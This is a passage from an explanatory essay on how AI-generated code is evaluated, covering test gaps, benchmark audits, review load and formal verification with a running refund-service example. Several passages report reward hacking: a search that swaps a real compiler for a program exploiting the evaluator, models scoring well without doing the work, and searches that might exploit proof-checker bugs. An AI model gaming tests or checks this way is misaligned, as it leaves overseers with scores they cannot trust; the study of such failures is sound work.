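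More search didn't reliably close the gap between visible and held-out test scores. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the search continued. In one run, the agent produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search later replaced it with a program that exploited the evaluator, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

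Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but didn't share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", although much of it looks like ordinary incomplete engineering that the visible tests missed. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest in the study had one.

Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened the gap on the compiler task by 25. An agent may have trouble satisfying many connected requirements at once, even when it can see from the tests what is missing.

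### Weaknesses outside the evaluator's workloads

A program can also do well on the workloads used in the search and badly on others. In *AICHILLES*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 30 programs from searches like those Cheng and colleagues ran on computer systems. Three search systems generated the programs for five applications, using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Their tool runs the original human-written program and the evolved one on the same valid input, looking for inputs on which the evolved program crashes, takes much longer, uses much more memory or gives a worse solution. Separate agents look for each kind of weakness, and the tool favours inputs that make the evolved program behave in new ways.

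It found 49 distinct weaknesses:

- 25 cases of excessive running time
- 11 cases of excessive memory use
- 7 crashes or other failures to produce a valid result
- 6 cases of worse solutions

One evolved program for mixture-of-experts models assigned copies of overloaded experts in batches of 20, using a list of the busiest experts. It crashed when a model had only eight experts because the list was too short. The original program assigned one copy at a time and handled the same input correctly.

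The researchers then tried to prevent such weaknesses. Warning the model about them in its instructions wasn't enough. When they ran the tool on every candidate during the search and heavily penalised any with a weakness, the tool found no weaknesses in the final programs. But much of the original improvement also disappeared. The gain over the human-written program fell from 19% to zero for placing models on chips, and from 49% to 3.9% for scheduling database transactions.

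These lost gains may have been real, because the tool searches for bad cases and some of them may almost never occur in practice. A database company might accept a rare slowdown for a large average improvement. The stricter search also did better on one task, balancing experts, where its gain over the original rose from about 12% to 21%.

This is also good evidence that computation can improve an evaluator. On the model-placement task, looking for weaknesses took 2.4 hours of processor time and about $9 in model usage. The tool still needed the original program as an example of acceptable behaviour.

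### Evaluators that are accurate but expensive

When an evaluator is accurate but too expensive to run on every candidate, a cheap screen can choose which candidates to run it on, as the proxies in Janus did. Suppose the shop has 1,000 candidates and a detailed simulation of its payment system costs $50 per run. Simulating all of them would cost $50,000. Screening them all at $0.50 each and simulating only the most promising hundred would cost $5,500.

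A screen's false rejections are more serious than its false acceptances. A false acceptance only wastes money, because the full evaluation still checks every finalist, but a screen that consistently scores an unfamiliar design too low may reject every good candidate that uses it.

Two studies from October 2026 looked at how to spend a limited evaluation budget. In Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, the candidates were scaffolds, which are programs that organise a language model's work. Each search proposed 80 scaffolds, and a full evaluation ran a scaffold on 300 tasks. Their method, EvalAlloc, has three stages:

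1. It runs the first ten working candidates on all 300 tasks, to find the tasks that best distinguish good candidates from bad ones.
2. It runs each later candidate on only 60 tasks, of which 54 are the same for every candidate.
3. After the search, it compares the candidates on more and more tasks, dropping the weaker ones each time, until one remains.

Testing candidates on the same tasks makes the comparison fairer, because otherwise a candidate might look better only because its tasks were easier. In a replay of earlier searches, estimates from shared, informative tasks ranked closely matched candidates correctly 73% of the time, compared with 63% for estimates from separate, random tasks.

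EvalAlloc used about half as many task runs as full evaluation. Its average test scores were slightly higher, at 0.708 against 0.697 with one search system and 0.723 against 0.709 with another. Each setting had only three runs, and results varied a good deal between runs, so it is safest to conclude that EvalAlloc did about as well as full evaluation. A simpler approach, which fully evaluated only the candidates that did well on 20% of the tasks, scored 0.695 and 0.701. Removing all feedback during the search and choosing carefully at the end was clearly worse, at 0.678 and 0.640.

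In *EvoAlloc*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model decide how much evaluation each candidate should get. It could discard the candidate, order a full evaluation or, on one of the two benchmarks, order a partial test first. The model revised its written strategy as results came in. Since discarding a candidate without testing it gives no evidence of whether the decision was wrong, the system also fully evaluated a random 30% of the discarded candidates.

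EvoAlloc needed 59% to 82% fewer full evaluations to match the final result of a search that fully evaluated every proposal. With the same number of full evaluations, its final scores were 8.7% to 12.0% higher, partly because it could consider more proposals. These figures don't count the work of producing the 50 example cases behind its starting strategy. On one benchmark, the search and the final score used the same 30 problems, so some of the gain may not carry over to new problems.

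Both studies used the full evaluation to define a good candidate. Spending the budget more carefully can produce the same results for less money, but if the shop's simulation leaves out repeated requests, choosing finalists carefully won't reveal which ones pay twice.

### When to keep searching

More search helps most when correct programs are rare among the candidates and the evaluator almost never accepts an incorrect one. A proof checker is the clearest example, provided the formal statement matches what the program is meant to do. More search stops helping once nearly every solvable task has an accepted program. It does harm when most of the programs accepted for the remaining tasks are wrong, or when candidates increasingly fit the tests instead of the specification.

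For a single task, another sample is worth drawing if

*p* × benefit of a correct program > *f* × loss from a wrong one + cost of the sample

In the earlier cost model, a refund program that overpaid by $4 lost the shop $200,000 before anyone noticed. Suppose a correct program would save it $2,000. With *p* at 0.20 and *f* at 0.05, each sample has an expected benefit of $400 and an expected loss of $10,000. The shop would do better not to run the search, even if samples were free. The shop breaks even when *f* is 0.002, the same value that gave 99% accuracy.

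The shop doesn't know *f* in advance, but it can estimate the error rate among accepted programs by having an engineer check a random sample against a more thorough standard. To be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%, the engineer would have to check about 300 programs and find nothing wrong. If 1% of accepted programs were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time. Writing better tests may take less work than checking that many programs.

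## What it takes to write and maintain a correct test suite

Even a one-sentence rule can take a lot of work to test. In the invented example, the shop's owner has set this rule: a customer who asks for a refund within thirty days of delivery, counted by the date where she lives, gets back what she paid for the item. A language model could draft tests from that sentence, but an engineer would still have to do or check the work below.

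### Testing one refund rule

The engineer first needs cases to test. For the deadline, she might try a request on day 10, which the service should pay, and one on day 45, which it should refuse. These tests are too weak, because a program with any deadline from 10 to 44 days passes both, and 34 of those 35 deadlines are wrong. Requests on day 30 and day 31 would rule out all 34.

Tests must also cover other details of the order. Four request dates, three kinds of discount, three payment methods and a choice between returning all or part of the order make 72 combinations (4 × 3 × 3 × 2). Testers often cover only every pair of values, which takes as few as 12 tests here. Those tests can miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions are combined, such as a voucher, a split payment and a partial return.

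Each test also needs an expected result, and some cases have more than one right answer. Suppose a customer buys a set of three identical mugs for $100 and returns them in separate parcels. A third of $100 isn't a whole number of cents, so one refund has to be $33.34 and the others $33.33. The owner's rule doesn't determine which parcel gets the extra cent. If the engineer's own program pays it last and she copies that program's answers into the tests, the tests will require $33.33 for the first mug and reject a valid program that pays the extra cent first. A fairer test returns all three mugs, then checks that the refunds add up to $100 and that each is within a cent of a third of that.

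The tests can't wait thirty days or send real money, so the engineer builds a test environment with a clock she can set, a database of made-up orders and a fake bank. The fake bank should imitate the real one's delays, refusals and lost replies. If it always replies at once, no test will show what the program does when a reply never comes.

Some tests pass on one run and fail on the next, although the code hasn't changed. For example, a test that uses the real clock might start just before midnight by creating an order delivered 30 days ago, then request the refund just after midnight, on day 31. A correct program denies the refund and fails the test. If each of 200 tests wrongly fails a correct program once in a thousand runs, and the failures are independent, the program fails at least one test about 18% of the time (1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>).

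If the engineer has the suite repeat any failed test and report only a second failure, it also hides real faults that come and go. A double payment that shows up in 5% of runs would be reported only 0.25% of the time. She has to find out why each unstable test fails before she can safely repair or remove it.

The suite needs more work when the rule changes, such as the earlier cut from thirty days to fourteen. If the cut applies only to orders placed from 1 November, the old tests remain valid for earlier orders, so the engineer gives them fixed order dates and adds tests for days 14 and 15 under the new rule. She also has to find tests that depend on the limit without mentioning it, such as a discount test that uses a request on day 20. The tests could instead read the limit from the same settings file as the program and adjust by themselves, but then they would also pass if someone typed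 41 instead of 14 in that file.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Klavis AI in which a similar problem comes up. Coding agents have to make 5 to 15 successive changes to one program. In one task, they write software that runs the programming language Lua and update it from Lua 5.1 to 5.5. Lua 5.3 began to treat whole numbers separately, so 10/2 prints as 5.0 instead of 5. The tests for that step have to check for the new result, and most of the benchmark's test suites also recheck behaviour that should have stayed the same.

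### How often carefully prepared tests are wrong

The extended HumanEval tests that Stroebl and colleagues used came from EvalPlus, a 2023 project that expanded the original tests about eightyfold. Many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

Tests that reject correct code became a bigger problem with larger tasks. SWE-bench, also from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a reported problem with the pull request (a proposed code change that can be reviewed before merging) that fixed it. The model receives the report and the old code, and writes a patch. The patch passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the original fix and doesn't break tests that already passed.

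In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Zeng and colleagues report that the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions.

Many faults survived that review. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) presented an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. They judged 59.4% of the 138 seriously faulty:

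- In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI's summary blames the tests for all of these, but its detailed account also counts faults in the task descriptions.

The 59.4% isn't representative of the whole benchmark, because the audit covered 138 tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are most likely to turn up among such tasks. About 82 of the audited tasks had unfair tests, so if the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share for the full benchmark would be about 16%. The selection also makes the audit better at finding tests that reject correct code than tests that accept wrong code, because a test that accepts wrong code makes a task look solved and therefore less likely to be audited.

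In one faulty task, the model has to change a tool in pylint, a Python code analyser, so that it reads type annotations. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the task description. A correct patch that gives the function another name fails with an import error.

A model can pass unfair tests by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly request, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes. Such tests can therefore favour a model that has seen the answer over one that has worked out a different correct solution.

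OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and the count of broken tasks was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

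This percentage is of the whole public set, but any broken tasks that the filter missed would raise it. The audit also counted tests that let incomplete solutions pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in the results.

Its explanation for the faults is plausible. Developers wrote the original tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and had no reason to allow for every other correct solution. A company that uses its own old tests to score new candidates could have the same problem.

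Zeng and colleagues tried to avoid it in their benchmark of 69 tasks. They based both the instructions and the tests for each step on the same existing material, such as a language specification or the original program's behaviour. Their tests check programs mostly from the outside, so a function's name doesn't matter unless the instructions specify it. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice, and each of the 574 steps has a reference solution.

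The team also tried to cheat its own tests. In a task to speed up encryption, a program that saved its answers and reused them when inputs repeated appeared to run 194 times faster, while the reference solution ran 38 times faster. The tests now change the inputs on every timed run. Such precautions should reduce errors, but they take many hours of skilled work.

### What maintainers would accept

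Code can pass a fair test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and they didn't know which changes came from people.

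The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for instance, METR reported 50%. By this adjusted measure, maintainers would merge roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the share was between a third and a half for most models.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, so they were false acceptances by the tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and the tests weren't meant to check for either.

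The study doesn't show that models are unable to write acceptable patches. The five models it tested are now old, and they had one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor normally would. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without their projects' usual automatic checks. They approved 68% of the changes that their own projects had already accepted, which suggests that human review is itself an inconsistent evaluator.

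METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI looked for unfair tests in tasks that its model kept failing. METR asked whether particular failed patches were good enough to merge, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong.

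### What the work costs

AI companies train models on tasks that come with an automatic grader, and many buy these tasks from outside suppliers. The prices give some idea of what a correct test suite costs. For a 2026 article from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in this business. Most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. A complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare.

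At an assumed $100 an hour, $200 to $2,000 would pay for 2 to 20 hours of work. The actual number of hours could be quite different, because the price also covers the instructions, quality control and the supplier's profit. Suppliers also have to make tasks hard enough to be useful for training, which the refund shop doesn't have to do.

The environment can cost far more than a single task. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts the price of a website copy for training agents at about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. But one copy may support hundreds of tasks, and a $20,000 copy used for 200 tasks adds only $100 to the cost of each.

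People in the business told Barber and Denain that their main difficulty was producing more tasks without lowering quality. One founder said experts were fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check. If no model solves a task, for example, the supplier may need another person to attempt it without seeing the answer, to check that it can be solved. Graders also need many rounds of repair because models find ways to score well without doing the work.

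Computing may cost more than the evaluator, though. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task during training, more than most tasks cost to buy. Training also reuses each task many times, whereas the shop would have to pay for its whole suite out of one project.

### Whether evaluation limits output

If evaluation takes this much work, it may limit how much software a company can finish. The clearest evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technical chief asked developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged.

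By April 2026, each active developer at the company was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company's total had risen 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for size, author and month.

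The company coped by changing how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%.

Review therefore slowed some changes but didn't stop the company from reaching its target. Its developers merged most of the extra code, with less human checking. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The reduced checking may have saved reviewers' time with little harm to quality, or it may have let more faults through.

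The effect of AI on output is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools. The main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, which is less than the overall increase. The company placed no limit on spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller gains.

By April 2026, the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main coding tool, or roughly $19 per pull request. At an assumed $100 an hour, $19 pays for about 11 minutes of a reviewer's time, so a careful review could easily cost more than generating the code.

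Review is often light in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI-related projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and that the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

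A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), examined how far extra code leads to finished software. It used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier. With all the tools combined, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%.

The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents work under the developer's supervision, and autonomous agents work alone.

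| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not reported |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If that output grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

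[*θA*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how strongly the stage depends on its input, and *σ* measures how easily that input can replace human effort. The results fit a *σ* of 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. If *θ* were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

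A bottleneck in evaluation would look like this, but the researchers assume that the later stages need human effort and then choose the *σ* that best fits the decline. Human effort in the model also includes design and coordination, so the estimate would be the same if developers had plenty of reviewers but couldn't agree on what to build.

The 180% figure includes autonomous agents, but the 30% figure excludes them because they couldn't publish releases themselves. Without agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

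Part of the remaining gap may come from how the study measures output. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that AI may inflate the measures of coding activity, for example by writing longer code for the same result. Releases can also contain any number of changes, so a team that publishes monthly may put twice as much into each release without publishing more often. Releases also come later than the code, and the increase in releases was still growing gradually after adoption.

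Developers may also have little reason to release more apps. The study found more new apps in several online stores, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet. More testing could help only in the first case.

A better experiment would give some teams, chosen at random, more reviewers or a better test suite without changing their coding tools. If evaluation limits their output, those teams should release more working software than the others.

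## What it takes to write a correct formal model of a system's states

A test suite checks the situations somebody thought to include. An engineer testing the refund service may never think of a crash after the bank pays but before the service records the payment, and ordinary tests rarely hit that moment by chance. With a state model, a computer can try every possible order of a few kinds of event. But the engineer has to describe those events correctly and state what the service must and must not do.

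### A small model of the refund service

In this illustration, the engineer models a single order with one returned item and assumes that the customer is entitled to her money. The state has four parts:

- the number of requests waiting (0, 1 or 2)
- what the service is doing (idle, about to pay, or about to record a payment)
- whether the shop's database shows a refund
- the number of times the bank has paid

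At the start, one request is waiting, the service is idle, the database shows no refund and the bank has paid nothing. Five actions can change the state:

1. **Receive:** the idle service takes a waiting request. It discards the request if the database shows a refund, and otherwise prepares to pay.
2. **Pay:** the bank pays, and the service prepares to record the payment.
3. **Record:** the service enters the refund in the database and becomes idle.
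4. **Resend:** the customer's phone sends the request again.
5. **Crash:** the service restarts as idle and forgets what it was doing. The database and the bank keep their records.

The invariant is that the shop never refunds an order twice, or *payments* ≤ 1. The model checker begins at the start, tries every possible action, and does the same from each new state it reaches. It stops when a state breaks the invariant or when it has no new states to try. The shortest failing sequence here has six steps:

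| Step | Action | Requests waiting | Service | Database | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 1 | Idle | No refund | 0 |
| 1 | Receive | 0 | About to pay | No refund | 0 |
| 2 | Pay | 0 | About to record | No refund | 1 |
| 3 | Crash | 0 | Idle | No refund | 1 |
| 4 | Resend | 1 | Idle | No refund | 1 |
| 5 | Receive | 0 | About to pay | No refund | 1 |
| 6 | Pay | 0 | About to record | No refund | 2 |

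The engineer might try recording the refund before paying it. The invariant then holds, but if the system crashes between the two steps, the customer doesn't get the refund, and the database entry blocks any further request.

A better repair is to give the refund an identifier and send it to the bank with every payment instruction. The bank ignores any instruction whose identifier it has already handled. At step 6, the bank then replies that it has already paid, the number of payments stays at 1, and the service can record the refund. The identifier has to come from the order. If it came from the request, a repeated request could get a new identifier and a second payment.

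After changing the Pay action, the engineer runs the checker again. The run takes only a moment, because the model has at most 54 states (3 × 3 × 2 × 3) if the checker stops at a second payment. Ten such orders modeled together would have up to 54<sup>10</sup> states, or about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which is far too many to check. The engineer therefore checks one or two orders and has to judge whether a larger number could behave differently.

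### Why the service must also pay

A service that throws every request away also satisfies the invariant, because it never makes any payments. The engineer therefore needs a second requirement, that the service eventually pays every valid request. In the notation of temporal logic, the two requirements are

□(*payments* ≤ 1)

□(*valid request* → ◇(*payments* = 1))

where □ means "at every point from now on" and ◇ means "now or at some later point". The first is a safety property and the second is a liveness property. Newcombe and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, describe safety as what a system is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

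The repaired service still fails the second requirement. It can receive the request, crash before paying, and restart with no pending request. If the customer doesn't send the request again, she never gets her refund. To fix this, the service can keep the request in its database until it has recorded the refund, and resume any unfinished requests after a crash.

Even then, the checker will find an endless loop in which the service takes the request, crashes, and repeats. No program can pay if it always crashes first, so the engineer adds a fairness assumption that the service eventually runs long enough to finish. If she went further and assumed that it never crashes, the checker would no longer find the lost request.

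"Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a refund after ten years would satisfy the liveness property. If the shop wants to pay within three days, the engineer has to add that limit.

### What a successful check leaves open

Even when the model satisfies both properties, the code may not match the model. A programmer might, for example, create a new identifier for each attempt to pay. According to Newcombe and colleagues, engineers at Amazon usually ask how they can know that the code matches a checked design, and the answer is "we do not know".

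A team can look for mismatches between a program and its model by recording what the program does as it runs and checking that the model allows it, but this covers only the recorded runs. A mathematical proof can cover every possible run, given certain assumptions about the machine and the outside world. With either method, the team can write the model once for a thousand candidate programs but has to check each one against the model separately.

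The assumptions can also be wrong. Suppose the real bank deletes identifiers after 24 hours, and the service is down for two days between paying and recording. When the service restarts and retries the payment, the customer gets a second $36, although this cannot happen in the model.

The engineer also has to know whether the model matches what the shop wanted. The customer in the original example bought two shirts in one order. If she returns the second shirt a week after the first, the shop owes her another $36, but a service that never refunds an order twice won't pay it. The invariant should have counted payments for each returned item. The checker can't detect this mistake because it only checks the model against the invariant, and the engineer wouldn't encounter this case in a model with only one item.

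### Amazon's experience with TLA+

Amazon Web Services has used the modelling language TLA+ since 2011. Newcombe and colleagues, who worked there, report that engineers got useful results within two to three weeks of starting to learn it. By the time of their article, engineers had used it on ten large systems.

One of these was the database DynamoDB, which keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The engineer who designed the copying mechanism had already tested it extensively and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed model in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and reviews of the design and code had missed it. He later added the design of a new feature to the same model, and the checker found a bug in that design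 too.

In another case, a team had already agreed on a fix for a bug that had appeared only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing a model. The model checker found the bug in seconds and then showed that the fix didn't work.

These reports come from people who promoted TLA+ within the company, and the first engineers to try it may have been unusually keen. Brooker and Desai (2025) write in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled with TLA+ as more teams took it up, probably because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Amazon therefore adopted P, a language in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send messages to one another, and has been developing it since 2019. In 2023 it added PObserve, which compares logs from real systems with the P model.

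The same specification can therefore check a design, serve as a test oracle and monitor the finished service, so the effort of writing it is spread across three uses. Models can also help engineers make systems faster. Amazon modelled how its Aurora database commits changes and found a way to cut the communication from two network round trips to one and a half without losing any safety property.

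But safety and liveness properties don't cover everything that can go wrong. If a service slows down briefly, its customers' programs may time out and retry, which adds to the load and slows the service further. Brooker and Desai count such failures among the most important causes of cloud outages. Amazon uses simulations to study them, because a system can get stuck this way without breaking any of its logical rules.

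### What it took to prove seL4

Trustworthy Systems, the group that built the seL4 operating-system kernel, went beyond modelling it and proved that its C code matches a formal specification. The group reports that 7,500 lines of C required 200,000 lines of proof, about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and new research.

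The first version of the specification took about four person-months to write, while the proof took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into general tools and methods. While working on the proof, the team also found problems in the specification and the design, and they made about 300 changes to the specification during the first stage of the proof.

Some changes to the kernel also took a lot of work to verify. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke many existing invariants, so the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof.

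The seL4 website reports no functional-correctness defects in the kernel's verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. The developers have found small defects in unverified parts, such as the code that starts the kernel, and in assumptions about compilers and hardware. They still test the verified code, partly to confirm that the specification describes what they intended.

Reusing the proof also takes less work than it used to. According to the seL4 Summit abstracts (2025), the share of Arm platforms with a verified version of seL4 rose from 13% to 90% in a year, and the developers added one new platform without any work from proof engineers.

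### Bugs in systems with proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that came with machine-checked proofs. In each, several computers keep copies of the same data. The researchers found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and the disk
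- 3 in the verification tools
- 2 in the specifications

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate, even though they looked for such bugs specifically and searched for more than eight months. In four widely used systems without proofs, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. The two groups of systems are too different to compare directly, but the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered.

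Many of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. In the Chapar system, the proved algorithm relied on a network that delivers each message once. The real network could deliver an old update again, and the server would then overwrite newer data with it.

One of the specification bugs closely resembles the duplicate refund. A system called IronFleet recognises repeated requests so that it doesn't carry them out twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require it. IronFleet's developers said they already knew about this and didn't consider it a bug, since the application using IronFleet could handle repeated requests itself. But a shop that assumed the proof covered repeated requests could have refunded customers twice.

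The researchers also built a tool to help find such missing requirements automatically. It disables random pieces of a program and checks whether the rest still passes verification. Across the three functions they tested, the average number of attempts it took to disable the protection without failing verification ranged from 18 to about 8,000.

A more recent example is lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean. Lean (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted the widely used zlib library into Lean code that passed zlib's test suite, and proved the code correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data below a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original data.

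*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes a test in which a Claude agent attacked the program's code after the proofs and documentation were removed. In about 19 hours, the agent's fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times. They found no memory faults in the proved code but two bugs elsewhere. A 156-byte ZIP file listed as containing an enormous amount of data could crash the program, because nobody had proved anything about the ZIP-reading code. The other bug was a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

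The compression theorem has a gap like the one in the first refund invariant. If the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, they would satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. Other checks, such as the test suite that lean-zip passed, should rule this out.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, according to Openwall (2026), someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both the core of Lean and an independently written checker accepted it, and three days later a programmer traced the result to a bug in Lean. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a bogus proof of that theorem that Lean had marked as correct. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. An automated search that counts every accepted proof as a success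 is particularly at risk, because it might find such a bug and exploit it.

### What AI makes cheaper

Proofs have become much cheaper. In Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software under human supervision, and an automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions about the code. Supervising the agent cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than verifying the software by hand would have, but the proofs missed several critical defects.

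The lean-zip project took about two months and 660 sessions with Claude Code, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The library's author, Kim Morrison, is one of Lean's core developers, so the AI had expert guidance. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that combines language models with conventional proof tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4. The seL4 developers had already decided what those theorems should state.

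If proofs took less effort, writing the specification would be a larger share of the work. In the seL4 project, the first specification took four person-months, less than 2% of the combined work on specification and proof. If the proof had taken one-thirtieth of the effort, it would have needed roughly eight person-months, and the specification would have been about a third of the total. The project would have taken far less work, but further improvements in proof writing would have helped less.

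AI might also write the models. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eleven real systems. It describes modelling such systems as expert work that takes months to years, much longer than the Amazon examples. The Amazon models described designs, while these models have to match the behaviour of actual code.

The researchers gave language models the code and a list of the actions to include, and asked for a TLA+ model. They then scored each model in four ways:

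1. whether it was valid TLA+
2. whether the model checker could run it without errors
3. whether it allowed the steps recorded in logs of the real system
4. whether it satisfied a set of invariants and liveness properties

The language models did well on a spinlock, a short piece of code that lets only one process at a time use a resource, but badly on Etcd Raft, a program of about 2,000 lines that keeps several computers in agreement. The best attempt at Etcd Raft satisfied 92% of the required properties but correctly reproduced only 15% of the actions in the code. A high score on the properties can be misleading because a formal model may satisfy them while describing some other system, just as a service that never pays satisfies the first refund invariant.

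Across the systems, the generated formal models violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties, partly because of missing or incorrect fairness assumptions. The language models all date from mid-2025, and current ones would probably do better. Even the weaker language models wrote formal models that reproduced known bugs in five of the systems.

But *SysMoBench* tests only part of the work, because people supplied both the required properties and the list of actions to include. Most other benchmarks for formal specifications and verified code use small programs, so they give little evidence about whole systems.

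Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, propose that users check the specification themselves. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for setting up computers remotely. Astrogator expresses a user's request in a formal language that reads almost like English. Once the user confirms that the formal version matches what she meant, a verifier checks the generated programs against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%.

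A request to copy a file shows why the user's confirmation matters. The request could mean a copy within the remote computer, or a copy in either direction between the remote computer and the one that controls it. The researchers meant a copy within the remote computer, but all six language models they tried copied the file from the controlling computer. A vote among the models would therefore have chosen the wrong program. The formal version specifies the source and destination computers, so the user can see the difference.

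The researchers write *U* for the set of programs the user would accept and ⟦*s*⟧ for the set of programs that satisfy the specification *s*. They expect *U* ⊆ ⟦*s*⟧, because a request usually leaves out details and so allows some programs the user wouldn't want. Astrogator can identify a program's assumptions and extra actions, such as installing additional software, so that the user can approve them.

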